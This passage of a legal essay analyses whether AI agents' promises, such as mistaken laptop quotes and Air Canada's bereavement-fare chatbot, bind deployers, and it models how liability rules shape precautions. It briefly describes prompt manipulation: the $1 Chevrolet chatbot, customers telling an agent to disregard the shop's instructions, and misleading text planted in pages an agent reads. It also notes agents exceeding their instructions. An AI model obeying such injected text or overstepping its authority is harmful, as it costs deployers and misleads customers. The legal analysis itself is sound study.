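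Lord Mance's test would let the firm escape the bargain, because any reasonable person who saw the order would realize that $12 was wrong. A court could also attribute the assistant's "knowledge" to its user. In the printer case, one buyer's brother woke him at about three in the morning and then ordered 330 printers for him. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to treat the brother's knowledge as the buyer's. The brother was a person, and an AI assistant may not know things in the same sense. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that this difference matters less than it appears, because the law has always inferred and imputed intent to serve its own purposes. If that is right, a log in which the assistant had flagged the price as a probable error might be enough for a court to treat the user as having known of the mistake.

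### Whether the deployer has accepted the risk

Under section 154(b), a party bears the risk of a mistake if it knew that its knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. A firm that deploys a language model can hardly deny knowing that such models sometimes invent things. The laptop shop knew that nobody would see the agent's prices before a sale, and it decided that a written instruction was enough protection. This rule can defeat large claims. The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) reports that the Supreme Court of Nevada adopted it in a case about a property company that wanted to cancel a multimillion-dollar purchase of undeveloped land.

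Dhanoa would use section 154(b) to decide when a firm has taken on the risk of its software. The trial judge in the cryptocurrency case had listed precautions that Quoine had not taken. Its pricing program gave no alert when it stopped working, for example, and nothing blocked orders at abnormal prices or checked that customers owned the assets they were selling. In Dhanoa's view, a firm that knowingly skips such precautions accepts that risk. Firms would only have to take the precautions that are usual in their business, not guard against every conceivable error.

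Donovan's case supports the opposite conclusion. The California Supreme Court held that section 154(b) didn't apply, even though every car dealer knows that newspapers make misprints. Knowing that errors happen in general is different from knowing that you lack a particular fact. The court also thought that no consumer could reasonably expect every advertised price to be accurate.

A deployer's position probably depends on what it did about the errors it expected. A shop whose price check failed once resembles the car dealership, which had a routine for catching misprints. A shop that saw its agent repeatedly break the limit in testing, and launched it without a check, comes close to deliberate indifference. The laptop shop relied on a written instruction and connected the agent directly to the checkout. It is closer to the second shop, since comparing a price with $1,080 takes very little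 code. Taking care doesn't usually excuse a breach of contract, but here it may affect whether the firm has to perform the contract.

Read literally, section 154 can go too far. A party that bears the risk gets no relief under section 153, even if the other side knew about the mistake. A shop that had accepted the risk of its agent's errors would have to sell a laptop for $12 to someone who knew the price was wrong. A court could avoid this by finding that the shop had accepted the risk of overgenerous discounts but not of selling goods for almost nothing. It could also apply the objective test, under which nobody can accept an offer they know the other side doesn't intend.

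In England and Singapore, the deployer's carelessness matters less. If a court finds that the customer knew of a mistake about the price, the contract is void however careless the deployer was. Only Singapore's equitable rule lets judges weigh that carelessness against the deployer.

### The $1 Chevrolet

In 2023, a user got the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a General Motors dealer in California, to "sell" him a new car for $1. He first gave the chatbot his own instructions about how to respond, then made his offer. No court ruled on the exchange, but he would almost certainly have lost.

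The price alone shows that he knew the dealership didn't intend the deal. The manipulation is a separate reason to let the dealership out of it, even if the price had been believable. Suppose a customer used similar methods to get the laptop for $840. Another buyer could honestly believe in that price, but this one knows it came from their own interference. Under section 153, the shop can rely on the customer's fault in causing the mistake. In Singapore, the interference would be good evidence of actual knowledge, and of unconscionable conduct if the court required that too.

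Bargaining hard with the agent is different from telling it to disregard the shop's instructions. Customers also ask human clerks five times for a better price, or mention that a rival charges $850, and if the agent gives in too easily, that is the shop's problem. But if the customer invented the rival's price to get the deal, that false statement may give the shop another way out.

Such a customer might argue that the shop chose to let software decide, so it is bound by whatever the software accepts. Dhanoa describes a much larger case in which someone made this argument. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that was run by programs on the Ethereum blockchain and had raised more than $160 million. An open letter in the attacker's name claimed 3,641,694 ether as a legitimate reward, because the code allowed the withdrawals, and threatened legal action that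 never came. Dhanoa warns that if courts treated code alone as the parties' agreement about risk, they would favor people like the attacker. The same objection applies when a customer has manipulated a chatbot into saying "yes".

Firms should usually be able to prove manipulation, because the chat log records what the customer typed. Manipulation is harder to prove when the customer plants misleading text elsewhere, such as in a document or web page the agent will read, because the conversation may then look innocent.

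### The laptop at $1,080, $840 and $12

| Price | American law | English and Singapore law |
|---|---|---|
| $1,080 | The sale stands | The sale stands |
| $840 | The sale probably stands | The sale stands |
| $12 | The shop can probably cancel | There is no contract if the customer knew of the error |

At $1,080, the agent has given the largest discount the shop allowed. If the shop later learns that the customer would have paid $1,200, it has only bargained badly, and no court would treat that as a mistake.

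At $840, the customer neither knew of the error nor caused it, so in England and Singapore the shop is bound. In the United States, the shop can point to the 32% error in Donovan and argue that it still has the laptop in its warehouse and can easily refund the $840. But its loss is small, and it skipped a cheap precaution against an error it had reason to expect. Its case is even weaker if the customer passed up a rival's $1,000 offer that has since expired, because a refund would no longer put the customer back where they started.

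A price of $12 is a 99% discount, slightly larger than the one on the printers. Nearly every buyer would realize that the price was a mistake, and a court could infer from the price alone that they had. A few might honestly take it for a promotion. Such a buyer would have a better case in England than in California, where the shop could still argue that the sale was unconscionable.

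## Liability without a contract: false statements, reliance and consumer law

A customer who can't enforce the agent's promise may still have lost money by believing it, as the laptop customer does by letting a rival's $1,000 offer expire. The usual claim for such a loss is negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada lost the best-known chatbot case on that claim.

### The bereavement fare

The Civil Resolution Tribunal set out the facts in its decision of February 14, 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate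 by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the same website with a policy that excluded requests made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply for it afterwards. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the outbound flight and, five days later, C$845.38 for a return flight on November 18. Moffatt first applied for a refund on November 17, the day before that flight, so the trip was arguably not complete even under the airline's own page. The tribunal didn't discuss this.

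Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then claimed C$880 in the tribunal, which hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners.

The airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that terms in its tariff (its standard conditions of carriage) protected it, and that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read the last argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it, whether on a static page or from a chatbot.

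### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers treated the complaint as a negligent misrepresentation claim. To succeed in such a claim, the claimant has to prove five things.

| Element | The tribunal's finding |
|---|---|
| The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care | Air Canada owed one as a service provider dealing with a consumer |
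| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot allowed claims after travel, and the linked page did not |
| The defendant made the statement negligently | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate |
| The claimant reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

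The finding on care is the weakest. Rivers noted that the airline had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but they don't show that the airline did anything wrong when it built or checked the chatbot. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets this gap and suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, to show that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

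Such evidence might not have protected the airline from liability. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) points out that a correct policy existed but nothing tied the chatbot's output to it. The airline controlled both texts, and an employee who compared them would have found the conflict in minutes.

Rivers aimed to set damages that would put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. He accepted C$380 as the reduced fare because the airline, which knew the real figure, offered no other figure. After adding taxes and charges, he calculated that the two flights should have cost C$979.48. He subtracted that from the C$1,630.36 he thought Moffatt had paid and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Both amounts in his subtraction were off by C$10. The tickets cost C$1,640.36, and the reduced total on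 his own figures was C$969.48, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

This is a reliance award, but it equals what Moffatt would have received if Air Canada had kept its chatbot's promise. The two measures match because Air Canada did sell bereavement fares to people who applied before flying. With a correct answer, Moffatt could have done so and paid the lower price. If the chatbot had invented the bereavement fare, a correct answer would have produced no discount, and Moffatt would have had to prove some other loss, such as passing up a cheaper flight.

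### What the tribunal did not decide

Rivers didn't enforce the chatbot's words as a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among private-law scholars, Enman-Beech (2024) thought the airline's position was weak in contract too. He suggested that fine print in the tariff might not bind a customer whom the airline's own chatbot had expressly told something different. Nobody tested that argument, because Air Canada described its tariff but never put the relevant part in evidence, so it is still unclear whether a properly proved term would have protected the airline.

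The decision didn't rely on apparent authority either, although that would have been a natural ground. Matthew Hoyle, an English barrister in the exchange that Enman-Beech joined, argued that even if the chatbot were a separate person, the airline gave it apparent authority to answer customers by placing it on the website. Hinojosa makes much the same argument for American law. Hoyle added that in England the Consumer Rights Act 2015 would have made the chatbot's statement a term of the contract, and that a firm can't exclude this rule. Moffatt might then have won in England without proving carelessness.

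Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court, and it binds no other tribunal or court. The arguments were also thin. Steve Hedley, who started the email exchange, called the problem "only rather superficially analyzed". Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, partly explains this by noting that the tribunal generally doesn't let lawyers represent the parties. An employee spoke for Air Canada, and it isn't clear whether they had legal training.

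An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine, for its article *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the airline's chatbot predated generative AI. Rivers heard no evidence about how it worked. His view that a firm is responsible for everything on its website doesn't depend on the technology, but his findings on care and reliance might. A deployer whose language model invents a policy can say that nobody wrote the false sentence and that the model passed its tests. The article also quotes Sookman asking whether customers can reasonably rely on an AI system when they know such systems make mistakes. The Hamm court has since rejected a similar argument from the cosmetic clinic.

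Meghan Bridges, a litigator interviewed in the same article, says the big unanswered question is whether the developer owes a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract. She thinks the question will reach a court as more firms use these systems. Kirsten Thompson, another lawyer, compares the developer to a staffing agency. When a temp does badly, the employer blames the agency for sending them, and the agency blames the employer's training. In the laptop sale, the developer would blame the shop's instructions, and the shop would blame the model for not following them.

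Enman-Beech raised the possibility that Air Canada may have committed fraud, not just been careless, because if it disclaimed all responsibility for its chatbot's statements, perhaps it had never believed they were true. The argument seems too strong for Air Canada, since failing to notice an error isn't the same as disbelieving a statement. It is a greater worry for a deployer that has seen its agent invent refund policies in testing and launches it anyway, because fraud at common law includes making a statement without caring whether it is true.

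No later decision is known to follow or distinguish *Moffatt*. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a July survey of chatbot liability, still traces companies' legal exposure to it. In October, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha's *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026) used it to predict how South African judges would rule, because no reported case there had dealt with a chatbot. Travel Market Report's *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada AI Chatbot Decision* considers the reasoning consistent with American law. That is fair for the five elements but needs qualifying for airlines, because the federal Airline Deregulation Act displaces many state-law claims about fares, though not claims that an airline broke its own contractual promise.

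*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a German court found Google's AI-generated summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The publishers complained about what strangers read about them, not about statements they had relied on themselves, so the ruling doesn't extend *Moffatt*. But it is relevant to Barry Allan's guess, in the exchange with Daly, that Air Canada might have borrowed its strange argument from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automated search results.

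### Promissory estoppel

Negligent misrepresentation is mainly about false statements of fact. If the agent made a promise and the customer has no contract, American law offers promissory estoppel, under section 90 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A promise is binding under that section if three conditions are met:

1. The person who made the promise should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act, or to hold back from acting.
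2. It did so.
3. Enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", so it can award less than the full value of the promise.

The classic case is *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965). A grocery chain assured a baker that $18,000 would be enough to get him a store of his own. He sold his bakery building and took other steps on the chain's advice, but the chain then raised the figure several times. The two sides never agreed on the terms of a contract, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court let him recover losses he suffered by relying on the promise, though not the profits he might have made from the store.

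Suppose the laptop agent writes, "We'll have these for around $840 next week, so don't buy elsewhere." That is probably too vague to be an offer, but the shop should expect a customer to do as the agent asked and wait, even if that means letting a rival's $1,000 offer expire. The doctrine can also help when a promise lacks consideration. If the agent promises a free repair to someone who bought a laptop last month, and the customer therefore cancels a discounted repair elsewhere, the promise may become enforceable.

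Estoppel won't help every customer whose contract claim fails. The promise must still be the shop's, so a customer who lost in contract because the agent had no apparent authority will usually lose here for the same reason. A customer who knew that $12 was a mistake can hardly claim that breaking the promise is unjust. English courts ordinarily allow promissory estoppel only as a defense, so a customer there generally could not sue on it.

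*Moffatt* would have been a borderline case under section 90. The chatbot described a refund procedure, which sounds like a statement of policy, but telling a grieving customer to submit the form within 90 days comes close to promising that the airline will accept it.

### What the laptop customer recovers

The choice of claim matters more for the laptop than it did for the flights. Suppose the agent wrote "I have checked, and this is approved" before quoting $840, which gives the customer a false statement of fact to base a claim on. The shop then cancels the order and returns the money. Each column below covers one claim and assumes the customer can prove it.

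| The customer's position after the refund | Contract | Negligent misrepresentation | Promissory estoppel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the same laptop elsewhere for $1,200 | $360 | $0 | $0 |
| Does the same, after letting a rival's $1,000 offer expire | $360 | $200 | $200 to $360 |
| Buys no laptop, and is left with a useless $60 case | $360 | $60 | $60 to $360 |

The customer can't add the columns together. Estoppel gives a range because the court can limit the remedy, and after *Red Owl* a customer should expect an award near the bottom of it.

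In *Moffatt*, a correct answer would have led the customer to the cheap fare. Here, a correct answer could not have led to an $840 laptop, because the lowest price the shop allowed was $1,080. A customer who could show that a properly working agent would have offered $1,080 might claim $120, the difference between that price and the $1,200 they now have to pay. The shop could avoid even this claim by offering the laptop at $1,080 when it cancels.

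Careful testing may be a defense to misrepresentation but not to estoppel, which, like contract, doesn't require carelessness. To claim estoppel, a customer must have acted differently because of the promise. Most customers whose order the shop cancels the next morning will have lost only the bargain, so they have no claim outside contract.

### Penalties for misleading statements

Individual claims also leave out customers who never sue. *Moffatt* concerned one passenger, but *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that the same error affected every customer who asked the chatbot about that subject. Consumer-protection law lets a public authority act against a misleading statement whether or not the statement binds the firm.

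Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the most specific guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on March 9, 2026. It says that firms are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the statutes behind it are.

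The CMA also expects firms to test an agent before launch, monitor it afterwards, and quickly change its prompts or workflows when it goes wrong. One of its examples is an agent that handles refunds but sometimes overlooks the firm's extended returns policy, which is nearly the opposite of Air Canada's problem. The guidance calls for a "human in the loop", but in its examples an experienced person regularly reviews the agent's exchanges rather than approving each answer. Such a reviewer might catch a repeated refund error after a few days, but would probably find the $840 sale only after the website had taken the payment.

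In the United States, the main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* summarizes deception under this rule as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what they do. A statement can be deceptive even if the firm was careful and the statement was not a contractual offer. But only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a misled customer who wants money has to use state law.

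The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His remark indicates whom the agency would pursue, though it is not a rule. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that two years earlier Ferguson had opposed penalizing Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The two positions can be reconciled because Rytr was a developer whose customers might misuse its tool, while a deployer uses its own agent to deal with its own customers.

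The FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI and deception in 2026, but it has little bearing on mistaken quotes. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), it targets companies that steer a system's output toward undisclosed objectives. A shop whose agent is unreliable and ignores its discount limit has no such objective.

Utah has addressed the autonomy argument by statute. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* chapter (2025), as amended in 2026, a firm accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection statutes can't defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement". This fits a chatbot's false answer better than California's section does, because it expressly mentions statements. Like California's, it only removes a defense, so the state must still prove the violation. A firm must also admit that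 its agent is an AI if a customer clearly asks, though an agent like "Quinn from BMW Toronto" could use a human name until then. The state can fine the firm up to $2,500 for each breach of that duty.

In the European Union, much of the pressure comes from general rules on misleading commercial practices, and the Hamm court applied German law of this kind to the clinic. According to Hogan Lovells, the EU's AI Act also applies to AI agents, notably through transparency duties, but no single set of EU rules fully captures the consumer and competition issues they raise. The European Commission may add more specific rules. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2025 consultation on the Act listed customer-service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts. The Commission scheduled the Act for the last quarter of 2026,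 according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page.

A regulator is unlikely to care about one canceled laptop order. But suppose the shop's agent often quotes prices below $1,080, and the shop routinely cancels those orders and refunds the money. Few of these customers would have a loss worth suing over, and some judges might excuse each sale as a mistake. The shop would still be attracting buyers with prices it doesn't honor, and price is plainly material to someone choosing a laptop. Once the shop knew about the pattern, it would struggle to convince the FTC or the CMA that each quote was an isolated error.

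## How the rule on binding changes a deployer's choices

A court rules on a disputed promise after the agent has made it. A deployer has to decide beforehand how much to spend on preventing such promises, and the likely rulings affect that decision. Hinojosa expects firms that must honor their chatbots' promises to keep meaningful human oversight, because they can no longer leave customers to pay for the errors of cheap automation. Her argument depends on three premises:

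1. If the agent's promise binds the firm, the firm bears the loss.
2. The firm can prevent the loss more cheaply than its customers can.
3. A firm that bears a loss will spend money on preventing it, up to the amount this saves.

### A shop with 100,000 conversations a month

Suppose the laptop shop has grown, and its agent now holds 100,000 conversations a month. In 400 of them (0.4%), the agent promises something the shop never authorized, such as a discount or a refund. These promises are worth $150 on average, so they total $60,000 a month. For $20,000 a month, the shop can buy a control that prevents 80% of these promises.

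What the control saves depends on how many customers hold the shop to its agent's word.

| Share of promises that customers claim | Monthly saving from the control | Net gain after its $20,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $48,000 | $28,000 |
| About 42% | $20,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $12,000 | −$8,000 |

A shop that expects a quarter of its customers to claim will not use the control, even if the courts would enforce every promise.

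### Unclaimed promises

The first premise is doubtful because many customers will never file a claim. Few people would go to court over $150, and some will believe an employee who tells them that the chatbot's promises don't count. Jake Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing Air Canada over a few hundred dollars.

The claim rate also depends on whether the customer has to act. In the $840 laptop sale, the website had already taken the payment, so the sale would have gone through if the manager hadn't noticed it. Nearly every customer in that position claims by default, whereas a customer promised a refund has to pursue it. The legal rule therefore puts more pressure on deployers whose agents can complete a sale than on those whose agents only talk.

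A deployer can also lower the claim rate. If 60% of customers claim, the control saves $28,800, for a net gain of $8,800. If the deployer instead makes the claim form so tedious that half of those customers give up, it saves $18,000 at almost no cost. A shop that cares only about money will choose the form, and its agent will keep making 400 unauthorized promises a month. Disclaimers and insurance are other ways to avoid the loss without improving the agent.

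Economists usually propose multiplying damages to make up for losses that go unclaimed. If a quarter of customers claim over a broken $150 promise, a court would award each of them $600. Contract law doesn't do this, because expectation damages stop at the value of the promise. Regulatory fines can make up some of the difference, and so can bad publicity, which prompted BMW Toronto to act.

Customers who don't claim may still take their business elsewhere, which gives the shop a reason to prevent broken promises whether or not the promises are binding. At a 25% claim rate, the control prevents 240 promises a month that the shop would otherwise have broken without paying a claim. The control is worth buying if each of those broken promises would have cost the shop about $33 in future profit. That is plausible for a shop with regular customers, but less so for one that sells each person a laptop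 every five years.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The second premise comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, Rasmusen (2004) applied this idea to human agents who make contracts that their principals want to disown. He set aside cases where the agent can pay for the mistake because they are easy, but an AI agent always presents the harder case because software can never pay.

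Rasmusen finds that the principal is usually the party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost. The principal selects, instructs and monitors the agent, and it can spread the cost of testing the agent over many transactions, while a customer would have to test the agent for a single purchase.

One of his examples closely resembles the laptop sale. In 1863, an agent agreed to buy 144 bales of cotton at 40 cents a pound, although his principal had secretly told him to pay 30 cents on average and not to take ownership before delivery in Memphis. Ninety bales burned before anyone could load them onto a boat. The US Supreme Court made the principal pay for them because it wasn't practical for the seller to ask about the agent's instructions.

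The same reasoning applies to the shop. If one conversation in five contains a promise, the 400 unauthorized promises are among 20,000 in total. Customers can't tell which ones are unauthorized, so they would have to check them all. At $2.50 per check, including both customers' and staff time, this would cost $50,000 a month, compared with $20,000 for the control.

When an agent's error is obvious, the customer can prevent the loss more easily than the deployer can. Rasmusen imagines an agent who offers $700 for a refrigerator listed at $400 to get it slightly sooner. The seller can see that something is wrong, but the absent principal can't. At $450, the seller would have no such clue. Rasmusen concludes that principals should be liable for small mistakes but not for large ones. That rule would excuse a firm for its agent's worst errors because customers can easily catch them, as with the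 $12 laptop.

A more serious objection is that the developer may be able to prevent harm at lower cost than a deployer such as a small shop, because the shop can't retrain a model that ignores its instructions. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that current agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" of AI agents, though she would adapt that law rather than abandon it. Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He would look at who can see the results of safety tests and who can change the agent's design. A large developer might be better placed than a small shop in all of these respects.

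Binding the shop can still give the developer a reason to reduce errors if the shop responds by switching to a more reliable model or making the developer pay for errors. Rasmusen explains that a principal and a customer can't easily bargain around a bad liability rule because the unreliable agent would be doing the bargaining. The shop and the developer don't have this problem because people can negotiate their contract, though a small shop may not be able to get useful terms from a large developer.

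### Estimating the loss

The third premise is that the shop knows roughly what its agent's errors cost. If its staff read 1,000 conversations, they should expect to find about four unauthorized promises. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%. Even if every customer claims, the control saves $12,000 a month at the lower rate and $120,000 at the higher one, so the shop can't tell from the sample whether to buy it. Reading 10,000 conversations would turn up about 40 and narrow the range to roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, where the control is clearly worth its price, but a small shop may never read that many.

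Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say the law can deter behavior efficiently only if someone can predict it. But the shop can budget for errors without predicting each one, just as retailers budget for shoplifting without knowing who will steal what. The analogy fails when errors are not independent. A faulty model update could repeat one bad promise in thousands of conversations before anyone looked, and the shop could not have predicted this from last month's average. Desai and Riedl also warn that the speed of AI agents might make their mistakes more frequent and costly than those of human agents.

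### When a firm takes too much care

A firm that spends up to what it saves may also spend too much. When the shop sells a laptop for $240 less than its minimum price, the $240 is a transfer to the customer, and the two together are no poorer. The promise causes a net loss only if people waste time or money because of it, or if goods go to someone who values them at less than they cost. If the shop paid $900 for the laptop and the customer values it at $870, the sale destroys $30 of value.

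Rasmusen models a different mistake, where the agent buys goods that are worth little to the principal and can't be resold for more. This loss is real, so his case for making principals careful is stronger for agents that buy things than for agents that give discounts.

If each of the shop's unauthorized promises causes a real loss of $40, the control prevents 320 × $40 = $12,800 of harm but costs $20,000. If customers claim every promise, the shop would still buy the control, because it saves the shop $48,000. A simpler control would cost $5,000 and prevent half of the promises.

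| Monthly cost | No control | $5,000 control | $20,000 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the shop, if customers claim every promise | $60,000 | $35,000 | $32,000 |
| To the shop, if they claim a quarter | $15,000 | $12,500 | $23,000 |
| To everyone together | $16,000 | $13,000 | $23,200 |

The simpler control is best for everyone overall. The shop chooses it if customers claim a quarter of the promises, but buys the expensive one if they claim them all. Two flaws in the incentive argument nearly cancel out at the 25% claim rate, but only because the invented numbers happen to put the shop's average cost per promise, $37.50, close to the real loss of $40. If nearly all of the $150 were a real loss, as it might be for people who book flights they can't afford because they were promised a refund, the expensive control would be best, but the low claim rate would stop the shop from buying it.

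The shop may also stop using the agent to discuss prices. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how much care someone takes in an activity from how much of it they do. If the agent's price discussions save $25,000 a month in staff time, a shop that has to honor every promise will end them, because its cheapest way to continue them costs $32,000. That would be a mistake, because with the simpler control the discussions would cost everyone together only $13,000. If they saved only $10,000, though, the shop would be right to end them.

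Hinojosa considers the objection that liability will make firms delay new technology or overspend on compliance. She replies that innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers doesn't deserve a subsidy. This is a good answer to a firm that strands its customers with bad travel advice, but a weaker one for discounts, where the customer would end up better off.

Fuller and Perdue questioned expectation damages, and if the shop owed only reliance damages, its costs would be closer to the real loss. But hardly anyone would sue for $40, so the shop might have almost no incentive to be careful. Customers would also have to resume checking promises, at a cost of $50,000 a month. Some excess caution may be worth accepting so that customers can rely on a firm's quotes without checking them.

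### Four rules compared

The law could treat an AI agent's promises as never binding, always binding, or binding only where the customer reasonably relied on them, or it could hold the deployer liable only if it was negligent. Each rule affects both the deployer and the customer.

| Rule | The shop's reason to take care | The customer's reason to take care | What a court must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
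| Never bound | Reputation only | Strong, since any promise may be worthless | Very little |
| Always bound | Strong | None | Whether the agent made the promise |
| Bound where reliance was reasonable | Strong, except for absurd promises | Enough to notice obvious errors | What a sensible customer would have believed |
| Liable only for negligence | Only up to the standard the court sets | Strong, since a careful shop pays nothing | Which precautions were worth their cost |

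Rasmusen rejects the first two rules because each leaves one side with no reason to be careful. Splitting every loss in half would give each side only part of the incentive it needs. He uses the economist Bengt Holmström's work on teams to explain that a rule for sharing losses works only if it punishes both sides or takes account of how careful each was. A court can hardly fine both a customer and a shop over the same laptop, so the rule has to consider how careful each was.

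Under the reasonable-reliance rule, a customer who ignores an obvious error loses the bargain, and the shop pays for all other errors. Rasmusen describes two cases in which the same auction company sold diamond rings that belonged to other people. In the first, from 1950, the buyer didn't get the ring. He had lent the company money and knew that it had bounced a check and was struggling to repay him. Three years later, an ordinary customer bought a ring that its owner had let the company display in public, and she kept it because she had no reason to be suspicious.

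Apparent authority and the law of mistake together come close to this rule. It slightly weakens the shop's incentive, because the shop doesn't pay for absurd promises. If those make up $15,000 of the $60,000 and the control prevents 80% of them too, the control saves the shop $36,000 instead of $48,000, which is still a substantial incentive. A bigger weakness is that the shop can defeat some claims just by giving its agent a title that suggests less authority.

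Under a negligence rule, the claimant has to show that the shop failed to take reasonable care. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that strict liability, by contrast, does not depend on how careful the defendant was. American courts sometimes define reasonable care with the Hand formula, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By this test, the shop must buy the $5,000 control, which prevents $8,000 of real loss. It does not have to upgrade to the more expensive control, which would cost another $15,000 and prevent only $4,800 more.

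In theory, negligence leads the shop to exactly the right control, but in practice a judge would need all of those figures. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the estimates, which are usually speculative. That might help if the system produces such assessments, but a shop's chat agent may not. A shop that expects a court to read them also has a reason not to ask for any.

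A negligence rule also gives the shop no reason to reduce the 200 errors that remain after it buys the control. The shop pays nothing for them, so it won't look for a better method that no court has yet required, or ask whether the agent should discuss prices at all. It does have a reason to keep good paperwork. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a firm's governance framework as "evidence of care" in tort cases, and such evidence helped the Hangzhou company win.

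For promises to customers, the reasonable-reliance rule seems the best of the four. It gives the shop a reason to reduce every believable error, and the court has to judge only what a customer could sensibly have thought, which is easier than estimating what software controls cost. It doesn't remove the excess caution over discounts.

### People who never dealt with the agent

Suppose the laptop agent tells a customer that a rival shop sells stolen computers. The rival received no promise and relied on nothing, so it has no contract claim against the shop. A price check would not block the statement, and the customer might be grateful for the warning.

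Kolt gives examples of an agent that runs an online business and unfairly charges customers different prices, or buys products that do great environmental damage. The shop's $60,000 doesn't include this harm, which may fall on people who have no contract with the deployer. Such conduct may even raise the deployer's profits.

Some precautions against bad promises would also protect outsiders. If the shop stops its agent from sending emails without approval, the agent can't promise refunds or slander rivals by email. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that no responsible director could authorize deploying an AI agent without measures that limit its authority and let the firm revoke it. But a deployer under pressure only from contract claims will choose the cheapest precaution against them, which may be a few lines of code that compare prices.

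A firm can also be careful about quotes and careless elsewhere. The chief executive in Desai and Riedl's case, who honored prices his software had misquoted, runs the telehealth company Medvi. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* accuses the company of running advertisements full of fake doctors and patients, apparently generated by AI. If that is right, he took less care with advertising than with prices.

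Riedl and Desai separate the "errant tool problem", where an agent exceeds its user's wishes, from the "bad tool problem", where it helps someone who intends harm. Making promises binding addresses only the first. A fraudster who uses an agent to make false promises never planned to keep them, so they won't test whether the agent stays within its limits.

Outsiders therefore need tort law or regulation. Ayres and Balkin want the law to make AI companies bear the costs of the risks they impose on society. They would hold firms responsible for carelessly training or supervising an agent, and for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for users or third parties. If a language model accuses someone of crimes it made up, they would treat the model like a defectively designed product. Each company that helped build the system would owe a duty based on its role. The slandered rival might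 then have claims against both the shop and the developer.

These claims mostly depend on negligence, so a firm can escape liability by proving that it was careful or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer shouldn't avoid liability for an injury just because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, and concludes that deployers already know, or ought to know, about this kind of harm. That seems right for familiar kinds of harm, but it won't help the first victims of a new kind.

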